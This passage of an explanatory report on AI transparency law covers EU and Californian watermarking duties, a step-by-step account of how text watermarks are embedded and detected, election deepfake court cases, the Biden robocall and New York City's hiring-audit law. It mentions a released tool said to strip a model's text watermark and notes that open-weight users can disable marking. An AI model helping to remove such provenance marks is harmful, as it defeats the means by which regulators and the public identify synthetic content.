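The exception for text is more generous, because a publisher does not have to disclose AI-written text if a human has reviewed it or it has been under editorial control, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can print a model's report of a council meeting without a notice if an editor checks it first, but a website that publishes the same report automatically must disclose that AI wrote it. The exception replaces a duty to disclose with a duty to check, much as New York's courts did for legal briefs. It is harder to enforce than the court rule because a regulator cannot tell from an article whether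 an editor reviewed it.

Providers have a separate exception for tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt from both duties.

### Dates, the code of practice and California

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, delayed part of it. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The deployer's duty was not delayed. Breaches of either duty carry the same maximum fines as breaches of the chatbot duty in Article 50(1).

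National authorities enforce these duties, and most are still getting ready. Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, is the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The report also says that common technical standards for marking and detection are unfinished.

Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. Lufthansa and Getty Images were among the signatories of the section on labelling. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Other companies must each prove to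 national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

For images, audio and video, the code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs none. Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge. They may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable.

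California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, places a similar duty on developers. According to the research centre CREATe, it came into force on the same day as Article 50. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Developers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company, the system and the time of creation, let users add a visible disclosure, and provide a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will also require large platforms to look for provenance data in uploads and show it to users, and will bar them from knowingly removing it. A federal law could override the scheme.

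### How software marks a file

Most companies write signed metadata to an open standard called C2PA. The International Press Telecommunications Council, the news industry's standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata, though it notes that the code never names C2PA. The generator computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. It writes a statement that AI made the file, attaches the hash and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody later alters the picture, the hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. But the statement is stored alongside the picture, so it can be deleted.

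A watermark is part of the content. In an image, watermarking software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, to form a pattern that a matching detector recognises.

In text, the only place to hide a pattern is in the choice of words. The watermark described earlier nudges a model towards a favoured half of its vocabulary. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a subtler method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, that leaves the odds of each word alone and changes only the source of the random numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the basic idea in 2022, and his scheme is the easiest to follow:

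1. The model gives each candidate for the next word a probability p.
2. The software uses a secret key and the few preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate.
3. It picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). Over many choices, each word still comes up with probability p, so readers notice nothing.
4. To test a text, the holder of the key recomputes r for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text of N words averages N, with a standard deviation of √N. Marked text scores higher, because the software favoured words with a high r.

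The strength of the evidence that a text is marked depends on how much choice the model had over each word. A 200-word unmarked text scores about 200, give or take 14. If the model had two equally likely candidates for every word, a marked text of that length averages 300, a score that unmarked text almost never reaches. If only one word in five involved such a choice and the rest were forced, the average is 220, which is too close to 200 to support a conclusion. Factual passages and computer code leave the model few choices, so they carry weak marks.

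Anthropic says that when Claude lightly proofreads human writing, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected, while a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the company's warning that human work can trigger the detector after only proofreading, formatting or translation. A French journalist who writes an article and has Claude translate it into English could therefore get a positive result for her own reporting.

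### Where the information gets lost

A mark has to survive every step between the generator and the viewer's screen.

| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| User downloads the file | Intact | Intact |
| User takes a screenshot or records the screen | Lost | Usually survives |
| User edits the file heavily, or rewrites the text | Often lost, or the signature fails | Weakened, sometimes destroyed |
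| Platform compresses the upload | Lost unless the platform copies it across | Usually survives |
| Platform shows the post | No use unless the platform reads it | No use unless the platform has the right detector |

Labels are often lost by accident. Metadata disappears when people copy, reformat or re-upload content, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, so the European code calls for a second layer of marking. People also remove labels deliberately. CREATe reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text. China bans supplying tools for malicious removal. The European code binds only its signatories, who promise not to market such tools.

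Marks are so easily lost that a missing mark doesn't prove content was made without AI. A watermark key works only on its own developer's output, so an editor who wants to rule out AI would have to try every developer's detector, and would still miss output from models that leave no mark.

These limits matter most for enforcing the duty on users. Suppose an advertising agency in Lyon posts a synthetic video of a film star with no notice. To prove a breach of Article 50(4), the authority has to show that AI made the video. If the generator's mark has survived, an inspector can run the developer's free detector and have evidence within minutes. Otherwise, the inspector needs the agency's records, an employee willing to talk, or the star's statement that she never filmed the scene. Her statement might be enough, but nobody could give one like it for a fake flood or a fake crowd. The authority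 would be left with software that guesses from the pixels, with the same kinds of error that make text detectors poor evidence against grant applicants.

China's rules also depend on AI services marking their output. A platform can tell viewers that a post is AI-generated only if the service that generated it embedded a label. If the label is missing and the user doesn't disclose the use of AI, the platform has to look for traces and can say only that it suspects the post is AI-generated. To catch users who don't label their posts, regulators therefore also need to require developers to mark their output.

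Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are the weak point in labeling because a user with modest technical skill can often switch off the software that adds the marks. The Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to open-source systems, but not to a model that nobody has built into a system. The code of practice asks open-source developers only to advise users, in their documentation, against removing marks.

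### How often platforms show a label

*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a bargain between developers and regulators, in which companies may build general-purpose tools fairly freely if they invest in helping people recognise synthetic content. In October 2025, Indicator, which published the guide, tested how well this worked by putting 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them, and Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools.

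The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month. It uploaded a video with C2PA metadata, made with OpenAI's Sora, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

Both tests predate the European and Californian duties, so the rates may have improved. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents the code as a continuation of the AI labelling that Meta says it has done since 2024. However, Article 50 changes what developers must do, and the tests show platforms failing to use marks that were already in the file. Platforms also have a commercial reason to be slow, because people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, according to Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, cited in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

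### What labels do to belief

Viewers understand the difference between labels. In a 2023 experiment described in Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which terms fitted which content. Participants associated "AI generated" with how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with deception. Legislators therefore need different terms depending on whether they want to warn people about deception or tell them how content was made.

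Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested how the neutral label "AI-generated" affects trust in news headlines among nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that it had only helped. This is an argument for the EU's exception for human-reviewed text, since a mandatory label would reduce readers' trust in a careful newspaper without making it more accurate.

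Labels do less to change what people do than whether they think AI was involved. Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people viewing social media posts. The labels convinced viewers that AI was involved, but had no significant effect on whether they would like, comment on or share the posts. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Participants who had read and believed a warning were still influenced by the confession when judging the person's guilt. Warnings don't seem to undo the impression a video leaves, and Gallegos and colleagues found that labels similarly did little to make political text less persuasive.

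Labelling only some fakes may also make the rest more believable. The best evidence is *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020), a study of warnings on false news headlines. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share only 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

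On those figures, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they appear on more than about 32% of them. Below that level, the extra sharing of unmarked headlines outweighs the drop for marked ones. Indicator found a labelling rate of 30%, which is close to that threshold. The comparison is limited because an AI label is a weaker signal than "false", and viewers who seldom see labels probably read less into a missing one. Still, it suggests that a scheme that labels a small minority of AI content could do no good, and that the labelling rate matters more than the design of the icon.

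Pennycook and colleagues also found that when they marked some true headlines as verified, false headlines without a warning no longer gained credibility, since a missing label no longer implied that a headline was true. The equivalent for pictures is a credential for real photographs, and some camera makers already use C2PA to record where an image came from. AB 853 will require manufacturers to offer such a credential on cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028.

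## Election deepfake laws, free speech and the chilling of lawful use

Rules on bots and labels require people to add words to what they publish. In the United States, such rules must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Since 2024, federal judges have applied the amendment to AI laws on elections and on prices, with opposite results.

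Much of the argument is about the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear a rule or the cost of defending themselves under it. A comedian who is fairly sure that a sketch is legal may still drop it if being wrong could bring a lawsuit. No one sues the comedian, so the loss doesn't appear in court records. American courts therefore let speakers challenge a law before anyone has enforced it against them, if the threat to their own speech is credible. They also require clearer wording in laws that restrict speech.

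### How closely courts examine a law

| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show | AI-related example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts or compels non-commercial speech because of its content | A compelling interest, pursued by the least restrictive means | California's election deepfake law failed |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not overly restrictive | A judge provisionally blocked New York's limit on rent-setting software |
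| *Zauderer* test | The law makes a seller disclose plain facts about its own goods or services | A reasonable link to preventing deception, without undue burden | New York's notice about algorithmic prices survived |

The test a court applies often decides the case. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, because the state has to prove that less restrictive methods would fail. The *Zauderer* test, which comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement, is lenient. It rests on the idea that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs customers, so a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about what is for sale.

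### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody and noted that it had been digitally altered. Elon Musk shared it on X without either warning, and users reposted it more than 240,000 times. Governor Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

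AB 2839 applied to people who distributed fakes. It covered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if it showed candidates doing or saying something they had not and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral chances. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such material could sue, even over a repost. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves, and satirists could publish satirical fakes, but both needed a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

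AB 2655 mainly required large online platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2839 on 29 August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. California compared the law to long-standing rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that defamation law lets only the injured person sue, and that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm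 be likely.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited a fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger. The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. He suggested several, including defamation suits, public education and Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter them. The later finding that a deepfake can sway viewers despite a warning partly supports the expert, but it also weakens the case for the disclaimer California wanted to require.

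Mendez also rejected the disclaimer requirement. He found that a disclaimer of the required size would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a mandatory notice on satire "would kill the joke". He held that the law was too vague for anyone to follow. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm her chances. The state's lawyer declined to say whether the law covered the Harris video.

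Mendez blocked AB 2655 on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal statute protects online services from most liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble, and did not rule on their free speech claims. California then agreed not to enforce it against any other platform under the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). Congress could revive laws like AB 2655 by amending Section 230, but they would then face the free speech claims that Mendez did not decide. Congress could not save AB 2839 this way, because a statute cannot change the First Amendment.

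Neither defeat is final. The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs, though Mendez's reasoning implies that the whole law is invalid. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The appeal over AB 2655 appears to still be pending. If the appeals court sets aside the judgment on that law, California's promise not to enforce it lapses.

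### Minnesota and the missing evidence of a chill

Minnesota passed a criminal law in 2023 that is still in force. It bans distributing a deepfake without the consent of the person shown if the distributor knows or has reason to know that it is a deepfake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence an election. The ban covers the 90 days before an election, and a 2024 amendment added the run-up to party conventions and the absentee voting period. State and local candidates who break the law lose their nomination or office.

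Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had voted for it in 2023 and later reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. One of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, submitted a declaration with citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) records the judge's view that the attorney general had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, the same duty that courts impose on lawyers over false citations.

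The judge nevertheless refused to suspend the law, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury of his own, because his video was labelled a parody and so fell outside the statute. Franson had standing because she had reposted the video without a label, but the court denied her emergency relief because she had waited 16 months to sue. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

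The California and Minnesota courts thus drew opposite conclusions about the same video. Mendez found that AB 2839 covered the plaintiffs' parodies because ordinary viewers had mistaken them for real recordings. The Minnesota court found that the parody label took Kohls's video outside the state's statute. His lawyers objected in a petition for rehearing, published by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), that the word "parody" appears in the title and not in the video, while only the video's realism matters under the statute. The court refused to rehear the case. Its reading protects Kohls, but it means that a video can be lawful where its maker posts it and arguably criminal when somebody shares it without the title.

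Kohls had also argued that the law would cost him income by frightening other people out of sharing his work. The court found no evidence for this and pointed to the 240,000 reposts. Those reposts are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the people reposting were presumably outside Minnesota and had never heard of its law, but Kohls offered nothing better. Chilling effects are hard to document, even for someone whose income depends on others sharing his work.

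X has also sued over the Minnesota law, and Kohls's case is on hold while the court considers coordinating it with X's constitutional claims. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's Section 230 claim failed because the company had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to sway an election. The intent requirement therefore shields the platform that carried the video to most of its viewers, leaving the people who post there as the law's main targets.

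### Why New York's pricing notice survived

New York requires a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price to print the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside it. The rule exempts insurers, some banks, ride-hailing fares based on distance and time, and discounts under existing subscriptions. Each breach can carry a penalty of up to $1,000, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

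The National Retail Federation sued, and Manhattan federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) quotes his opinion at length. Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and found the notice factual, because a business has to print it only when it is true. The retailers argued that it would make customers think the prices were exploitative, but he called this speculation. He also rejected the claim that the notice was controversial. Shops may dislike it, as restaurants disliked printing calorie counts on menus, but they remain free to tell customers that algorithmic pricing is a good thing.

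The retailers have appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation's summary of its brief supporting them, calls the notice a "large and ominous disclaimer" and says that the state never showed any public harm. Rakoff dismissed the suit before either side had presented evidence, so if the appeals court thinks customers may misread the notice, it can send the case back for a fuller hearing.

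In August 2026 the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026) explains that a disclosure rule may require information about a company's own services, but this law failed because it required information about customers. The pricing notice looks safe by that standard, since it describes how the shop set its own price.

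The California and New York cases differ first in the kind of speech involved. Kohls was mocking a politician, while a shop showing a price is trying to make a sale. The burdens also differ, because a line of text beside a price leaves the price readable, while a disclaimer that covers a satirical video ruins it. Finally, the New York law depends on whether a shop used personal data to set a price, which the shop knows. The California law depends on whether a video will make voters think less of a candidate, which nobody knows when posting it.

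On this reasoning, California's rule that large companies must not pass off customer-service bots as human would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since it concerns a company's own service. The election half of the state's 2018 bot law is more vulnerable. The law is least clear when a company must report on something other than what it sells. A federal judge upheld New York's law requiring social media companies to disclose details of their content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. In 2024, however, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California reporting law for social media companies because it considered the compelled speech non-commercial.

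States take a greater risk when they ban a practice than when they only require notice of it. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, describes a 29 September ruling on a New York law that forbids landlords to set rents on the advice of certain software. Judge Valerie Caproni held that the software's recommendations are commercial speech and provisionally blocked the law under intermediate scrutiny, though she called it a "close call". Devlin thinks the same reasoning threatens the One Fair Price Act, a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes that bill as a shift from disclosure alone to a ban.

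### The Biden robocall

The robocall that Mendez cited was a favourable test of punishing the user. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to stay home and save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted arranging the calls without Phillips's knowledge. He said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI could be in campaigns. The authorities therefore had a confession, and Mendez's order would still let a state punish this kind of message because it interfered with voting.

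| Proceeding | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, against Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024 | Kramer refuses to pay |
| FCC against Lingo, the phone company that carried the calls | Settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
| New Hampshire's criminal case against Kramer | Jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, June 2025 | None |
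| Federal lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Default judgment after Kramer failed to appear, late 2025 | Kramer refuses to pay the voters $22,500 |

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a technology-neutral law against falsifying the number a call appears to come from, so the fine did not depend on the AI voice. He had displayed the number of a local political figure who had no part in the scheme. He did not physically place the calls, but the FCC treated him as having initiated them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. He wrote the script, hired somebody to clone the voice, chose the number and directed another company to send the calls.

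The criminal charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Juries do not give reasons, but both arguments were about the election rather than AI. Technology-neutral law can fail for reasons unrelated to technology. A statute like Minnesota's might have covered the calls more easily, since it does not require the person imitated to be a candidate, though Kramer could still have disputed whether the primary was an election.

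When the fine became final, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel told robocallers that "we will find you, and you will pay", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024). The FCC found Kramer, but the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reported that he was still refusing to pay more than a year later. Under the FCC's order, an unpaid fine goes to the Justice Department for collection. The only party known to have agreed to pay anything is Lingo, a regulated business that needs to stay on good terms with the FCC.

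### What honesty about AI costs

Kramer broke the law on purpose, but disclosure duties mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. The best evidence about these duties comes from psychology. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged professors, supervisors, subordinates and others on work ranging from analysis to art. Participants trusted people less when they disclosed that they had used AI. The researchers attribute this to participants seeing AI-assisted work as a less legitimate way of doing the job.

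Rewording the disclosure or telling participants that it was mandatory, as a legislator might try, did not prevent the loss of trust in people who disclosed using AI. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it remained. In their later experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

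Other researchers have found similar penalties, with some exceptions. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes an earlier pair of experiments in which people believed news less when they thought generative AI had written it. Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent. In their hiring experiment, however, managers who often used AI themselves preferred candidates who did too, and the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. The labels that Gallegos and colleagues put on political messages did not make the messages less persuasive. Disclosure therefore seems to harm mainly the user's reputation. That harm may fade as more of the people judging use AI themselves, though the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust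 you less* leaves that question open.

None of these experiments tested a law, but they show that people who comply with a disclosure duty can lose trust. Let *d* be the loss of trust from disclosing, *e* the larger loss from being exposed, *f* any legal penalty and *q* the chance of exposure. On average, people are better off hiding AI use whenever *q*(*e* + *f*) is less than *d*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure and there is no legal penalty, they are better off hiding it unless the chance of exposure is above one half. A penalty eight times as large as the loss from disclosing lowers that threshold to one in ten. Outside the courts and a few cases like ICML's planted phrases, the real chance of exposure is probably below one in ten.

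In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Over half of the employees who used AI said they had concealed it or presented its output as their own work. Some may have hidden it to avoid an employer's ban. A legal duty to disclose AI use probably would not reveal all of this unless somebody could check.

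Better enforcement of disclosure rules would lead some people to give up AI when disclosing it would hurt them more than the tool helps. An accountant who saves 20 minutes by having a model tidy a letter to a client gains little and may lose some of the client's confidence by disclosing its use. If hiding it is too risky, the sensible choice is to write the letter without help. This chilling effect is strongest for small, harmless uses of AI. Detectors that wrongly flag honest work add to it by giving even people who follow the rules a reason to avoid AI.

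There is little evidence on the effects of the laws themselves. No published study appears to compare how much people use AI before and after a disclosure duty, or in states with and without one. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used monthly traffic figures to show that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after news of American government surveillance broke in June 2013. A similar study could follow AI use among lawyers in the Texas and Florida courts, which changed their rules on different dates. For now, the clearest sign of withdrawal is that therapy apps blocked users in states with bans. This shows companies leaving a market, which is easier to observe than people deciding not to post something.

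### Deterrence on purpose

Defenders of use-side rules reply that some deterrence is intended. A law against impersonating a candidate to keep voters at home is supposed to frighten people like Kramer, and verification duties are meant to make lawyers hesitate before filing a chatbot's citations. Even the disclosure penalty may be fair. If a client trusts a report less after learning how the consultant wrote it, the disclosure was relevant, and the consultant had no right to the extra trust.

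This reply is convincing where the conduct is harmful, but less so for disclosure. A law that requires a broad "AI-generated" label disadvantages honest people because readers wrongly assume that AI did all the work. It would help to require notice only above a stated level of AI involvement and to describe in the notice what the AI did, although the rewording that Schilke and Reimann tried did not restore trust.

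Mendez's order offers fairly practical guidance for drafting election deepfake laws. He suggested that California could restrict its law to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to verifiable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only candidates who were actually harmed sue, which would keep a satirist's other political opponents from doing so. Minnesota's requirements of knowledge and intent protect some people who share deepfakes carelessly, but most political speech, including Kohls's, is intended to influence an election.

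A law confined to lies about voting procedure would cover a fake notice that the polls close at noon, but not a realistic video of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate could sue for defamation, but would probably not get a judgment until long after the election. Broadening the law to cover flattering fakes as well as hostile ones would answer one of Mendez's objections, but it would restrict more speech and make the law harder to defend as the least restrictive means. California's legislature could also fund fact-checking and public education, as Mendez suggested, without telling anyone what to post.

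## AI in hiring and other decisions about people: New York City and Colorado

A job applicant who is rejected after software ranks them low may never learn that software was involved. Laws on automated decisions therefore require deployers such as employers, landlords and banks to tell people about the software and, in some places, to test it for discrimination or have a human reconsider the result. New York City has enforced such a law for hiring since July 2023. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect.

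### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates or employees.

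The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The notice to candidates must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation. The city's rules do not require the employer to offer a different process, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to accept it or withdraw.

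An employer that breaks the law owes $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give a required notice, and there is no cap on the total. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, plus any penalties for missing notices.

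Local Law 144 does not require the tool to treat groups equally. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software selects women half as often as men and still comply. But the audit would give rejected women useful evidence for a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor takes each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group.

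Suppose a retailer's software screens 2,000 applicants, with these invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 600 | 168 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 350 | 84 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 250 | 55 | 22% | 0.73 |

The tool moved forward 22% of Black men and 30% of white men, a ratio of 0.73. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If the auditor compared only men with women, the selection rates would be 28.1% and 26.5%, and the ratio of 0.94 would not suggest discrimination. The city's rules therefore require ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

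Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. If 55% of white men and 44% of Black men score above the median, the ratio for Black men is 0.80. This method doesn't account for how far above the median people scored. A tool could place equal shares of two groups above the median but fill the top 5% almost entirely from one of them. The ratio would still be 1.00, even if the employer interviewed only that top 5%.

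An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means fewer than 40 people, so the audit might not show that the tool rejected all 35 Native American applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems encountered in building software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas, such as concerns about demographic inclusiveness, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself. Eticas sells such tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but the gaps are easy to confirm. For example, an employer can meet the audit requirement without testing for bias by age or disability.

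### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Local Law 144 covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules in three cases: when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

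An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a rating of past experience. If it weights them at 40%, 35% and 25%, the score counts for more than either of the others and the employer needs an audit. If it weights them at 30%, 40% and 30%, it does not need one, although a low score would still cost many applicants the job. Only the employer knows the weights, and it may never have written them down.

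In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, much as an applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that their software played too small a part in their decisions to be covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. A missing audit is therefore much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a cited case that a judge cannot find.

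Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really be that even-handed, but employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. An employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 can stop using the tool, give it less weight, or conclude that the law never covered it. Publishing the ratio would invite lawsuits, and the chance of a fine for not publishing has been very small. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

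Published audits have remained rare. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the first six months and attributes the low number to employers' "unfettered discretion" over whether they are covered. Researchers who tried to collect every public audit had found 116 by early November 2024, and had trouble locating and archiving them.

### The Comptroller's audit

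In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department mostly waited for complaints, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a staff member told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

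Very few people complained. Better call routing would help only a little, because applicants who receive no notice do not know there is anything to complain about.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had taken the companies from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers with published audits, so it had checked none of the hundreds that had published nothing. Its staff had not used the formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

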